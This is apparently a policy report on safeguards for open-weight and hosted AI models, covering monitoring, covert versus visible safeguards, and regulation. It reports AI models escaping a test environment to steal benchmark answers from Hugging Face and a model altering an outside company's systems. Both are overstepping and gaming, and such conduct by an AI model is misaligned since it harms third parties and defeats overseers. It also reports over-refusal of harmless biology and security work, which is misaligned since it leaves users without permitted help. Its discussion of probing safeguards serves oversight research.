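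A successful rerun also does not prove that the host uses that classifier. To confirm this, an auditor would need access to the host's logs, or hardware attestation that covers the monitoring software. Hosts have some reason to keep thresholds private, since people who want to misuse the model would study them. They have less reason to keep the policy's text private, because customers need to know the rules.

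### Monitoring without keeping everything

Businesses often send hosts material that they can't lawfully or safely let others store, such as medical notes or unreleased source code. Under a zero-retention contract, the host processes each request and then deletes it.

Classifiers still work under these contracts because they need the text only briefly. Microsoft may continue automated checks for customers who have opted out of storage and human review. If the checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, it can limit the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. A reviewer can't go back to see what led up to a flagged request.

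A host can also keep a record of the flags and delete the text. According to the April version of AWS's policy, Bedrock used classifier results to look for repeated violations but stored no requests or answers. This protects privacy well, but the host can't check later whether a flag was correct, and a wrongly accused customer can't point to the original request. That is a serious loss for both when fewer than 2% of flags are correct.

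Hosts are giving customers less choice about data retention for some of the most capable closed models. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, normally stores no requests to other companies' models but requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS lets certain business customers use Fable without retention until the end of 2026. After that, it plans to let them hold the encryption keys and store the logs in their own accounts, which would give them more control over the logs while keeping them available for automated checks.

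Hosts can also use aggregate analysis, which studies groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic's tool Clio sorts conversations by topic and gives analysts summaries of the groups. For its frontier models, Google Cloud may break logged text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments, to study how people use the models. Such methods can show, for example, whether requests for phishing emails doubled in a month, without revealing who wrote them.

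Tools that summarize activity across many accounts are less suited to finding one dangerous customer. If a tool hides every group with fewer than 50 accounts to protect privacy, a lone attacker with an unusual plan won't appear. Rao and colleagues cite the Clio researchers, who describe this as a trade-off between privacy and detail and warn that Clio can't establish what a user intended. Removing names from individual records doesn't always protect privacy, because the times and details of someone's activity can identify them.

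Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. Rao and colleagues cite work which found that the law may bar hosts from sharing logs without consent, and that contracts with business customers may also forbid it. Aggregate results are easier to publish. A host could release monthly totals for flags, reviews, suspensions and successful appeals without quoting any requests, though it would have to combine very small categories.

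### When safeguards stop the defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first gave the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

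Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models at first. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had refused "a large part of that work". These refusals hampered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. On 21 July, the American company OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had carried out the attack during a test. They had broken out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test, which allowed them to carry out the attack.

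This one case supports only limited conclusions. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, and Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure how much time it lost to the refusals. It also says that the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises security teams to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, partly so that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stay in-house.

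Still, the case shows why an average false-positive rate can mislead. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests might flag most requests from a team investigating a break-in, because the team's evidence consists of the commands the classifier was trained to catch. The same problem affects other professions. AWS mentions police analysts who read threats and health workers who process notes about patients in crisis, and acknowledges that safety filters can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need.

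More information about the customer would help. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider had no way to verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems and that an authorised team was studying them. OpenMined develops technology for this kind of verification, so it has an interest in making that argument. A simpler remedy is to vet defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. Advance vetting works for a well-known company with a security team, but a small hospital that has never heard of such programmes would have to apply during an emergency.

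### After the download

None of this monitoring covers downloaded copies, and Tse and colleagues note that the developer can't trace a particular case of misuse to a source. A company that runs the model for its own staff can monitor them, but it has no duty to tell the developer what it finds.

Tse and colleagues suggest looking at misuse of comparable hosted models for indirect evidence of how people misuse downloaded ones. If a host sees a surge in attempts to write a new type of fraud message, people with downloaded models are probably trying the same thing. But the comparison is biased, because people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave monitored services. Hosted traffic may show which kinds of misuse exist, but it is a poor guide to how common they are elsewhere.

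Researchers can also test whether the modified versions that people publish still refuse harmful requests, and count their downloads. They can't tell from a download count whether someone used the model to commit a crime or to study its safeguards.

Watermarks and fingerprints can sometimes link a text, an image or a recovered model file to a known model, though even a perfect match would not identify the person who ran the model. UK AISI compares tracing models to taking fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which is useful even though some offenders avoid leaving any. In its view, the main obstacle is getting the platforms that distribute models to adopt these methods.

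Incident reports show actual harm most directly. But participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and each existing database uses its own criteria. Victims may also not know that an AI model was involved, or which one.

Hugging Face had a full log of the attacker's actions but couldn't tell whether they came from a hosted or a downloaded model. It found out because OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems and contacted Hugging Face. If the attacker had used a downloaded model on private hardware, no provider would have had matching records.

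## Should users be told when a safeguard acts on their request?

A safeguard can be visible, so that the user knows it has acted, or covert, changing or weakening an answer without notice. When commercial models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the security team saw the refusals and switched to another model. If a safeguard had covertly weakened the analysis instead, the team might have relied on a poor answer.

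In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with both visible and covert safeguards, and replaced the covert kind within days. The model is closed-weight, but the host of an open-weight model could weaken answers in the same ways.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, plus extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic's launch post lists three areas these safeguards cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request in one of them, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and said it happened in less than 5% of sessions.

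Anthropic disclosed a fourth safeguard only in the system card, not in the launch post. The system card is 319 pages long, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage. Flagged users would stay on Fable 5 and get less effective help without being told. Anthropic named three ways of doing this: changing the prompt, adding a small set of trained weights, or using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.

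Anthropic estimated that the fourth safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% of their requests or more. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be about 3%.

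Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards. The company's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a technical safeguard would also stop those who ignored the ban. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the restriction, because it competes with these developers.

Critics found the passage within hours. Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) pointed out that a developer who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had acted. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the lack of notice "shockingly hostile". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group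 Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. Telling users about the restriction wouldn't answer Howard's objection, which is about who gets access.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other three areas. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a covert safeguard can be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now called this the wrong trade-off. Goldman reports that the company also warned that users might see more false positives while it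 refined the new classifiers.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The next day it suspended access to both models after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, and later restored access. The covert safeguard therefore ran for three days at most, and outsiders had little chance to measure its effects.

The reversal didn't satisfy everyone. Before it, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, had accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, and asked why it hadn't used one here. He welcomed the reversal but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

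### The case for covert safeguards

A visible block immediately shows anyone trying to get round it that an attempt has failed, so they can change it and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites research by UK AISI in which this kind of feedback helped an automated search succeed. A covert safeguard makes the result ambiguous, because a weak answer could also be an ordinary mistake by the model. Someone with bad intentions may waste days on poor advice, whereas a visible block would have sent them straight to another provider.

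Covert safeguards can also benefit other users. A visible safeguard needs a wide margin around dangerous requests to withstand probing, and many harmless requests fall inside that margin. If a covert safeguard can work without most of it, fewer people are interrupted, and the developer can release the model without first spending months making the safeguard robust. Users flagged by mistake still get an answer. On this view, everyone else gets a better model sooner, while a very small group gets somewhat worse help with one kind of work.

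The argument about feedback is strongest when users can't judge the answer for themselves. A company that trains large models often can, because it can run the code and measure its speed. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how much this matters. One expected a state to work out the pattern within hours, while another replied that someone who had never seen the unrestricted answers would have nothing to compare the restricted ones with. Nobody has published a measurement of how much longer it takes to get past a covert safeguard than a visible one, so the size of the security benefit is a guess.

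If covert safeguards are more robust, it is also odd that Anthropic didn't use them for hacking and biological weapons, where misuse could do more immediate harm. An outright block may be safer there because even a weakened answer about a weapon is too dangerous to give. If so, covert weakening suits only areas where partial help does little damage, and there is less to gain from secrecy in those areas.

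*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) weakens the argument about speed. It explains that Anthropic chose to launch the model with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A developer can therefore ship a visible safeguard quickly if it accepts more false positives, as Anthropic did for frontier development after the backlash.

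That leaves precision as the main advantage of the covert version. It may well have been more precise, since Anthropic expected false positives to rise once it made the safeguard visible. But the 0.03% estimate covers all the traffic affected, whether or not Anthropic meant to restrict it. Out of 10 million requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 3,000, and the estimate would be the same whether 100 of those requests were harmless or 2,700. Anthropic published no false-positive rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much precision it gained by hiding the safeguard.

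### The case against

Users can't report a safeguard's mistake if they don't know it acted. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and seeing the system fall back to Opus 4.8. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Most health and classroom questions now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

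Besides relying on user complaints, Anthropic can check the Fable 5 traffic it retains for false positives, and it consulted experts on the new biology rules. But a request to speed up training code can look the same whether it comes from a student or a rival laboratory, and the student can explain the difference only if they know a safeguard acted on the request. After the reversal, one commenter on the forum post saw a notice that they had been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch otherwise.

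Covert weakening can also have unintended side effects. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 mentions that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. The company found no increase in signs of distress in the model with the version it launched, but that does not measure how often the model's reasoning went wrong. A user who ran into such a failure would have had no reason to blame a safeguard.

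Visible blocks are also much easier for outsiders to study. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester sent 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set to Fable 5, 15 in each of eight subjects. It blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
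| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

With so few questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the overall pattern couldn't be, and anyone with an account could have repeated the test. A covert safeguard would have been far harder to measure. If it lowered the model's success rate on a type of programming task from 80% to 70%, a tester would need about 290 tasks with the safeguard and another 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. The public couldn't run the second set because they couldn't switch the safeguard off.

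Hidden changes can also corrupt research. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. It also reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8, so readers can see a likely reason for the lower score. If the safeguards had covertly weakened those answers, an outside researcher would have recorded the lower score as the model's ability. The forum post describes safety researchers who couldn't work out whether their projects counted as frontier development and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic hasn't published which requests triggered the safeguard, so outsiders can't tell how many experiments it would have spoiled.

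Critics also feared that the scope would grow unnoticed. There is no evidence that it did, but three days is a short time. If the affected share had risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, users would at most have noticed some answers getting worse, which could have many causes. Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier in 2026 about quiet changes to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A published total would make growth visible only if someone outside the company could check it.

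People whom the safeguard probably never affected also lost trust. If 5% of organisations train models of some kind, at least 50 of them had reason to wonder whether the safeguard had caused a bad answer for every organisation it actually affected. Most of the evidence for this loss of trust comes from public posts by critics, some of whom build competing or open models. Nobody has published figures on how many customers stopped using Fable 5 or avoided it for certain work.

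On balance, hosts should tell users when a safeguard changes or blocks an answer. Most of the objections to covert safeguards apply to any covert safeguard, whereas the advantages depend on figures that developers could measure but haven't released. Hosts can still investigate an account or report a crime without warning the customer, because neither requires giving deliberately bad answers.

### Four levels of disclosure

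A host can disclose that a safeguard exists, tell a user when it acts on their request, publish how often it acts overall, and let an independent auditor inspect it. The Fable 5 safeguards differed on all four.

| What the company discloses | Cyber, biology and distillation | Frontier development, at launch | Frontier development, after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a policy exists | Launch post and system card | System card only | Revised system card and public statements |
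| That it acted on this request | Yes | No | Yes |
| How often it acts overall | Less than 5% of sessions for all three together | An estimated 0.03% of traffic | No figure in the revised description |
| What an auditor may inspect | Outsiders tested resistance to jailbreaks, mainly for hacking | No outside inspection announced | No outside inspection announced |

After the reversal, users learned more about their own requests, but the public had less information about how much traffic was affected overall. In the revised system card, Anthropic replaced the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The older estimate also can't be compared directly with the 5% figure for the other safeguards, because the 0.03% is a share of traffic and the 5% is a share of sessions, which can contain many requests.

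Outside testing was the weakest level throughout. UK AISI and other testers tried to get past the cyber safeguards, which shows how well the safeguards stop determined attackers but not how many harmless requests they block. To find that out, an auditor would need a sample of flagged requests or a set of harmless ones to run through the classifier.

A covert safeguard could meet three of the four levels if the host announced it prominently, published how often it acts, and let an auditor check both the total and the mistakes. Users still wouldn't know whether it had acted on their own requests, but they would have some protection against errors and against the safeguard gradually being used for more purposes. A host that believes it has a good reason for secrecy should do at least this much.

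### A transparent design for hosts of open-weight models

Suppose a school's network administrator asks a hosted open-weight model to explain a suspicious script, and the host's classifier flags the request. In a transparent system, the administrator gets a refusal with the rule number, the policy version and a link for appeals. The policy is public, so the administrator can check whether the rule covers the script. If it doesn't, the host's staff can reverse the decision and clear the account for similar work. Hosts that delete requests immediately can ask the customer to resend the text with the appeal.

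A dated change log covers the policy, the classifier and any default prompt, so anyone comparing two experiments can see whether the safeguards were the same for both.

Every month the host runs its classifier on the same collection of requests and publishes the share of harmless requests it blocked and the share of harmful ones it missed. An auditor should keep part of the collection private, and the host should break the results down by profession.

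The host keeps the thresholds private but lets an auditor inspect them, and it publishes a hash of the settings file each time the file changes. The public then learns when the host altered the thresholds but not what they are, and the auditor can confirm which file was in use on a given date.

Parts of this design already exist, mostly around closed models.

| Part | Where something like it exists | What it lacks |
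|---|---|---|
| Versioned written policy | AWS and Microsoft publish monitoring terms; OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy | The terms are too general to explain a particular block |
| Reason with each block | Anthropic's API returns a category | A category is less specific than a rule |
| Change log | Anthropic's system card has one, and its August post announced the new biology classifier | The post describes the new rules without printing them |
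| Appeal route | Microsoft usually lets customers respond before suspending them | This concerns the account, not a single blocked request |
| Error rates on a fixed test set | The pseudonymous test of Fable 5 | An outsider ran it, on a small set |
| Private thresholds open to auditors | The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers auditors' independence and access | A standard doesn't oblige any host to open its settings |

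A fixed test set would make developers' claims easier to check. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that its cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. If both models were tested on the same set, customers could see how large the improvement was.

The wording of a notice matters too. In the pseudonymous test, which ran through Claude Code, a blocked question about natural selection in giraffes produced an error saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. That explanation was wrong and could alarm a student. A better notice would say that an automated filter had flagged the topic and might be mistaken.

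Notices give some feedback to people who want to misuse the model. A host can limit this by naming the rule without revealing which words triggered it, and by reviewing accounts with many blocked requests. The largest burden is likely to be staff time. A small host can publish a policy and a change log with little work, but it may struggle to answer appeals within a day.

### What public weights add

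The public could not download an unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to see what the covert safeguard had changed. But with an open-weight model, users can send the same requests to the host and to an unmodified copy, and compare the answers.

As with other endpoint audits, a difference could also come from compression or a different default prompt. Comparing two topics helps to separate these causes. The user picks tasks on the topic that the host may be restricting and equally difficult tasks on another topic, then calculates:

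extra loss = (copy's score − host's score on the suspect topic) − (copy's score − host's score on the other topic)

Suppose the copy solves 80% of the tasks on the suspect topic and the host's version solves 62%, while on the other topic they solve 75% and 73%. The extra loss is 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points. Compression would probably have lowered both of the host's scores by similar amounts, so a safeguard aimed at the suspect topic becomes a more likely explanation. With 300 tasks per topic on each system, chance would rarely produce an extra loss of more than about 10 points. The user could ask the host to explain the gap, or give the results to an auditor who can inspect the host's settings.

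Public weights also make covert safeguards less useful to the host. Someone trying to misuse the model can compare the host's responses with those of an unmodified copy and recover much of the feedback that the secrecy was meant to deny them. If they can run the unmodified copy, they don't need the host's version. A covert safeguard would then mainly affect people who can't run the model elsewhere or don't think to compare, including most of the host's honest customers.

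## What do laws and official bodies require?

Of the European Union, the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers of the most powerful open-weight models to test them for serious risks and answer to a regulator for the results. California makes the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found, but lets them choose the tests. The US federal government has a voluntary review programme, which apparently leaves out open-weight models. China closely regulates AI services offered to its own public, but its main guidance on open-weight models is only advice.

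| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Testing | What the public sees | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary open-source models | Binding | No required tests | Summary of training content | No routine reports |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding | Evaluations, including adversarial tests | Summary of training content | Notification of the model; serious incidents |
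| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | More detailed version of the Act's tests | Summaries of safety reports, where necessary | Full safety report before release |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developer's choice | Transparency report; safety framework from large developers | Critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developer's choice | Much the same as in California | Incidents within 72 hours |
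| US federal review | Voluntary | Apparently closed models only | Very little | Terms not public |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Advice | Self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks | Risk disclosure encouraged | No binding reports |

### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers must normally write technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

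Providers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because weights reveal little about the training data.

Many open-weight models may not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models licensed only for research or non-commercial use, and models that the developer charges for. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot AI and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue that outside hosts earn from some of their models. A model with that condition probably falls outside the exemption, even though anyone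 can download it.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. The Act's preamble notes that compliance is harder to enforce after an open-source release, which is a good reason to be stricter beforehand. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

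The *Code of Practice* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. It was published by the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Signatories agree to keep each version of their documentation for ten years and to answer requests from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days. For a model with systemic risk, they also agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to send the AI Office a safety report before release.

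The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI and the French developer Mistral but no large Chinese developer. Meta had refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

Most of this information goes to officials, who must keep it confidential. The Code only encourages signatories to publish their documentation, and requires them to publish summaries of safety reports only "as necessary". An outside researcher may therefore learn that a report exists but be unable to check the tests in it.

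The Code's security commitment doesn't require signatories to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exception resembles the argument from marginal risk, and it makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little. But each powerful open-weight release removes the duty to secure every weaker closed model.

There is little enforcement to judge so far. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, so that model does not qualify for the extra time.

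### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any fine-tuning reaches that threshold. The new provider has to document only the modification.

This threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Someone who uses little computing power to strip a model's refusals does not become a provider under the guidelines, whereas a company that uses a lot to teach the model Finnish might. If all small changes counted, thousands of hobbyists would need to write documentation. The Commission could avoid this by keeping the threshold and adding a separate test for changes that deliberately remove safeguards.

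The original developer's licence can also change who is responsible. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. Tencent has excluded the EU in its licences for some Hunyuan models. A European company that overlooked this clause could breach the licence and take on the provider's legal duties.

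### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has no exemption for open weights. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report with each release, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them.

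Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

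The revenue limit spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but revenue is the wrong measure for open-weight models because the risk depends on what the model can do. A start-up with little revenue can publish a model that thousands of other companies then run.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 after amendments. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

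President Trump has tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and his administration has asked Congress for a single national standard. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law. In September 2026 Rob Reich of Stanford and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley were still advising California's technology department on how to implement SB 53, which suggests that no federal law had replaced it by then.

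### The federal review and open weights

The Trump administration has created a programme to review advanced models for safety. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the programme secretive, and "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse could face export controls. It apparently excludes open-weight models. CAISI tests some of these, including GLM-5.3, but it published its GLM-5.3 assessment after the weights were released.

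MacCarthy reports no official reason for the exclusion and attributes it partly to lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. The lobbyists argued that open models help small companies compete. MacCarthy agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think this justifies exempting them from safety reviews.

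During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet through a configuration mistake and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the new version less strictly. If anything, it should get the stricter review, since Meta can't withdraw it once the weights are public.

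Reviewers can test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This responds to the objection that review is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because closed models stay under their provider's control.

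Another objection is that the government couldn't enforce a negative result. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that a US ban would mainly stop law-abiding users. MacCarthy points out that most people get the weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or use a large cloud company's servers, and that US law can reach both. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model out of most American businesses, but it would do much less to stop a foreign group with its own servers. MacCarthy accepts that stopping such groups needs cooperation with China.

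These enforcement problems are much smaller before release, at least for American developers. If Meta showed reviewers a dangerous model while its weights were still private, nobody would need to track down copies. The government can't require the same of a Chinese company that publishes from Beijing. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026 while the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MacCarthy wants to make safety reviews a condition of selling any model in the US, which would also give American negotiators something to offer China. His proposal would need a mandatory programme, and in August he was still hoping that Congress would create one.

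### China

China's binding rules apply mainly to services. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers a model to the Chinese public must deal with illegal content, act against users who break the law, keep records and report to the authorities. Hosts in China therefore have a legal duty to respond to misuse, a duty that the AI Act and SB 53 don't impose on a company that only runs someone else's model. The measures don't cover a developer that publishes weights without offering a service to the Chinese public.

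The most relevant official document for open-weight models is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that TC260 worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

The framework is fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of open-source models, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because their developers alone set the rules, outsiders have trouble auditing them and users can't adjust them.

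央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, as saying that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told the same outlet that routine professional testing still falls short in several areas, including back doors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, so the system Li describes is partly still a plan.

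The framework also sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, according to 华侨网's interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In it, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework isn't compulsory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. A Chinese developer that ignored it would be taking a risk even if it broke no law. Tse and colleagues add that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks and on who is responsible for security.

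The advice may become law. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that China's revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI. It also covered drafts of a broader AI law in October (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). Experts wrote those drafts, so they show what scholars want more than what the government has decided.

### Will Beijing restrict releases?

In July 2026 analysts warned that Chinese policy might soon change (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance these aims.

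Openness has served China well so far. Webster notes that it puts Chinese technology into products around the world, attracts investors to start-ups and challenges the high prices of American companies. It also helps firms that don't have enough chips to serve every customer themselves.

Some observers expect the Communist Party to restrict open models once dissidents can use them. Webster thinks this is unlikely because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to use to reach people. He considers a cyberattack on Chinese systems or a demonstration involving biological weapons a more plausible trigger. Even then, Beijing could require developers to filter training data or add other safeguards instead of banning releases. Officials may also feel they have time, because American labs are likely to encounter new dangers first.

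On 17 August Webster asked whether the Chinese government would accept an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos. Eleven days later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Chinese laboratories were still publishing frontier weights in November, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Webster is confident that the government could have stopped such releases. The government therefore probably found the risk tolerable, although it may also have had no process for judging that risk.

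Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) warns that official support is not guaranteed to continue, and companies may close their models for business reasons. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, then went back to publishing the weights of its top model with Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek's December policy of withholding some models is also the company's own decision.

### One fine-tuned model under three systems

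Suppose a company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tunes it to answer questions about insurance, and sells access in Europe and California. The model uses 50 billion weights to process each token, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the operations needed is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

That gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25. The model is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far below California's threshold for a frontier model.

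The company fine-tunes the model on 200 million tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. To become the model's provider in the EU, it would need to use a third as many operations as the original training did, or 4 × 10^24, which is nearly 67,000 times as many as its fine-tuning used.

| | Chinese developer | Company that fine-tunes and sells access |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training summary, risk tests and incident reports | Must tell users that they are dealing with AI; no separate model documentation |
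| California | Nothing under SB 53 | Summary of the data it used, under a separate law |
| China | Framework 3.0 as advice; binding rules if it serves the Chinese public | Nothing, unless it serves the Chinese public |

In Europe, the developer of an open-weight model is responsible for most of the required documentation, though it may have no office there. A company that builds a product on the model is entitled to documentation from the developer, but if it doesn't arrive, the company can do little beyond complaining to the AI Office or switching models. The AI Office can also restrict a model whose developer doesn't comply, which could leave the company without a product.

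If the Chinese developer had trained the model on 30 trillion tokens instead, training would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. With a genuinely open licence, the developer would owe the company no technical documentation. DeepSeek's V3, the base of R1, would be in this position. It uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

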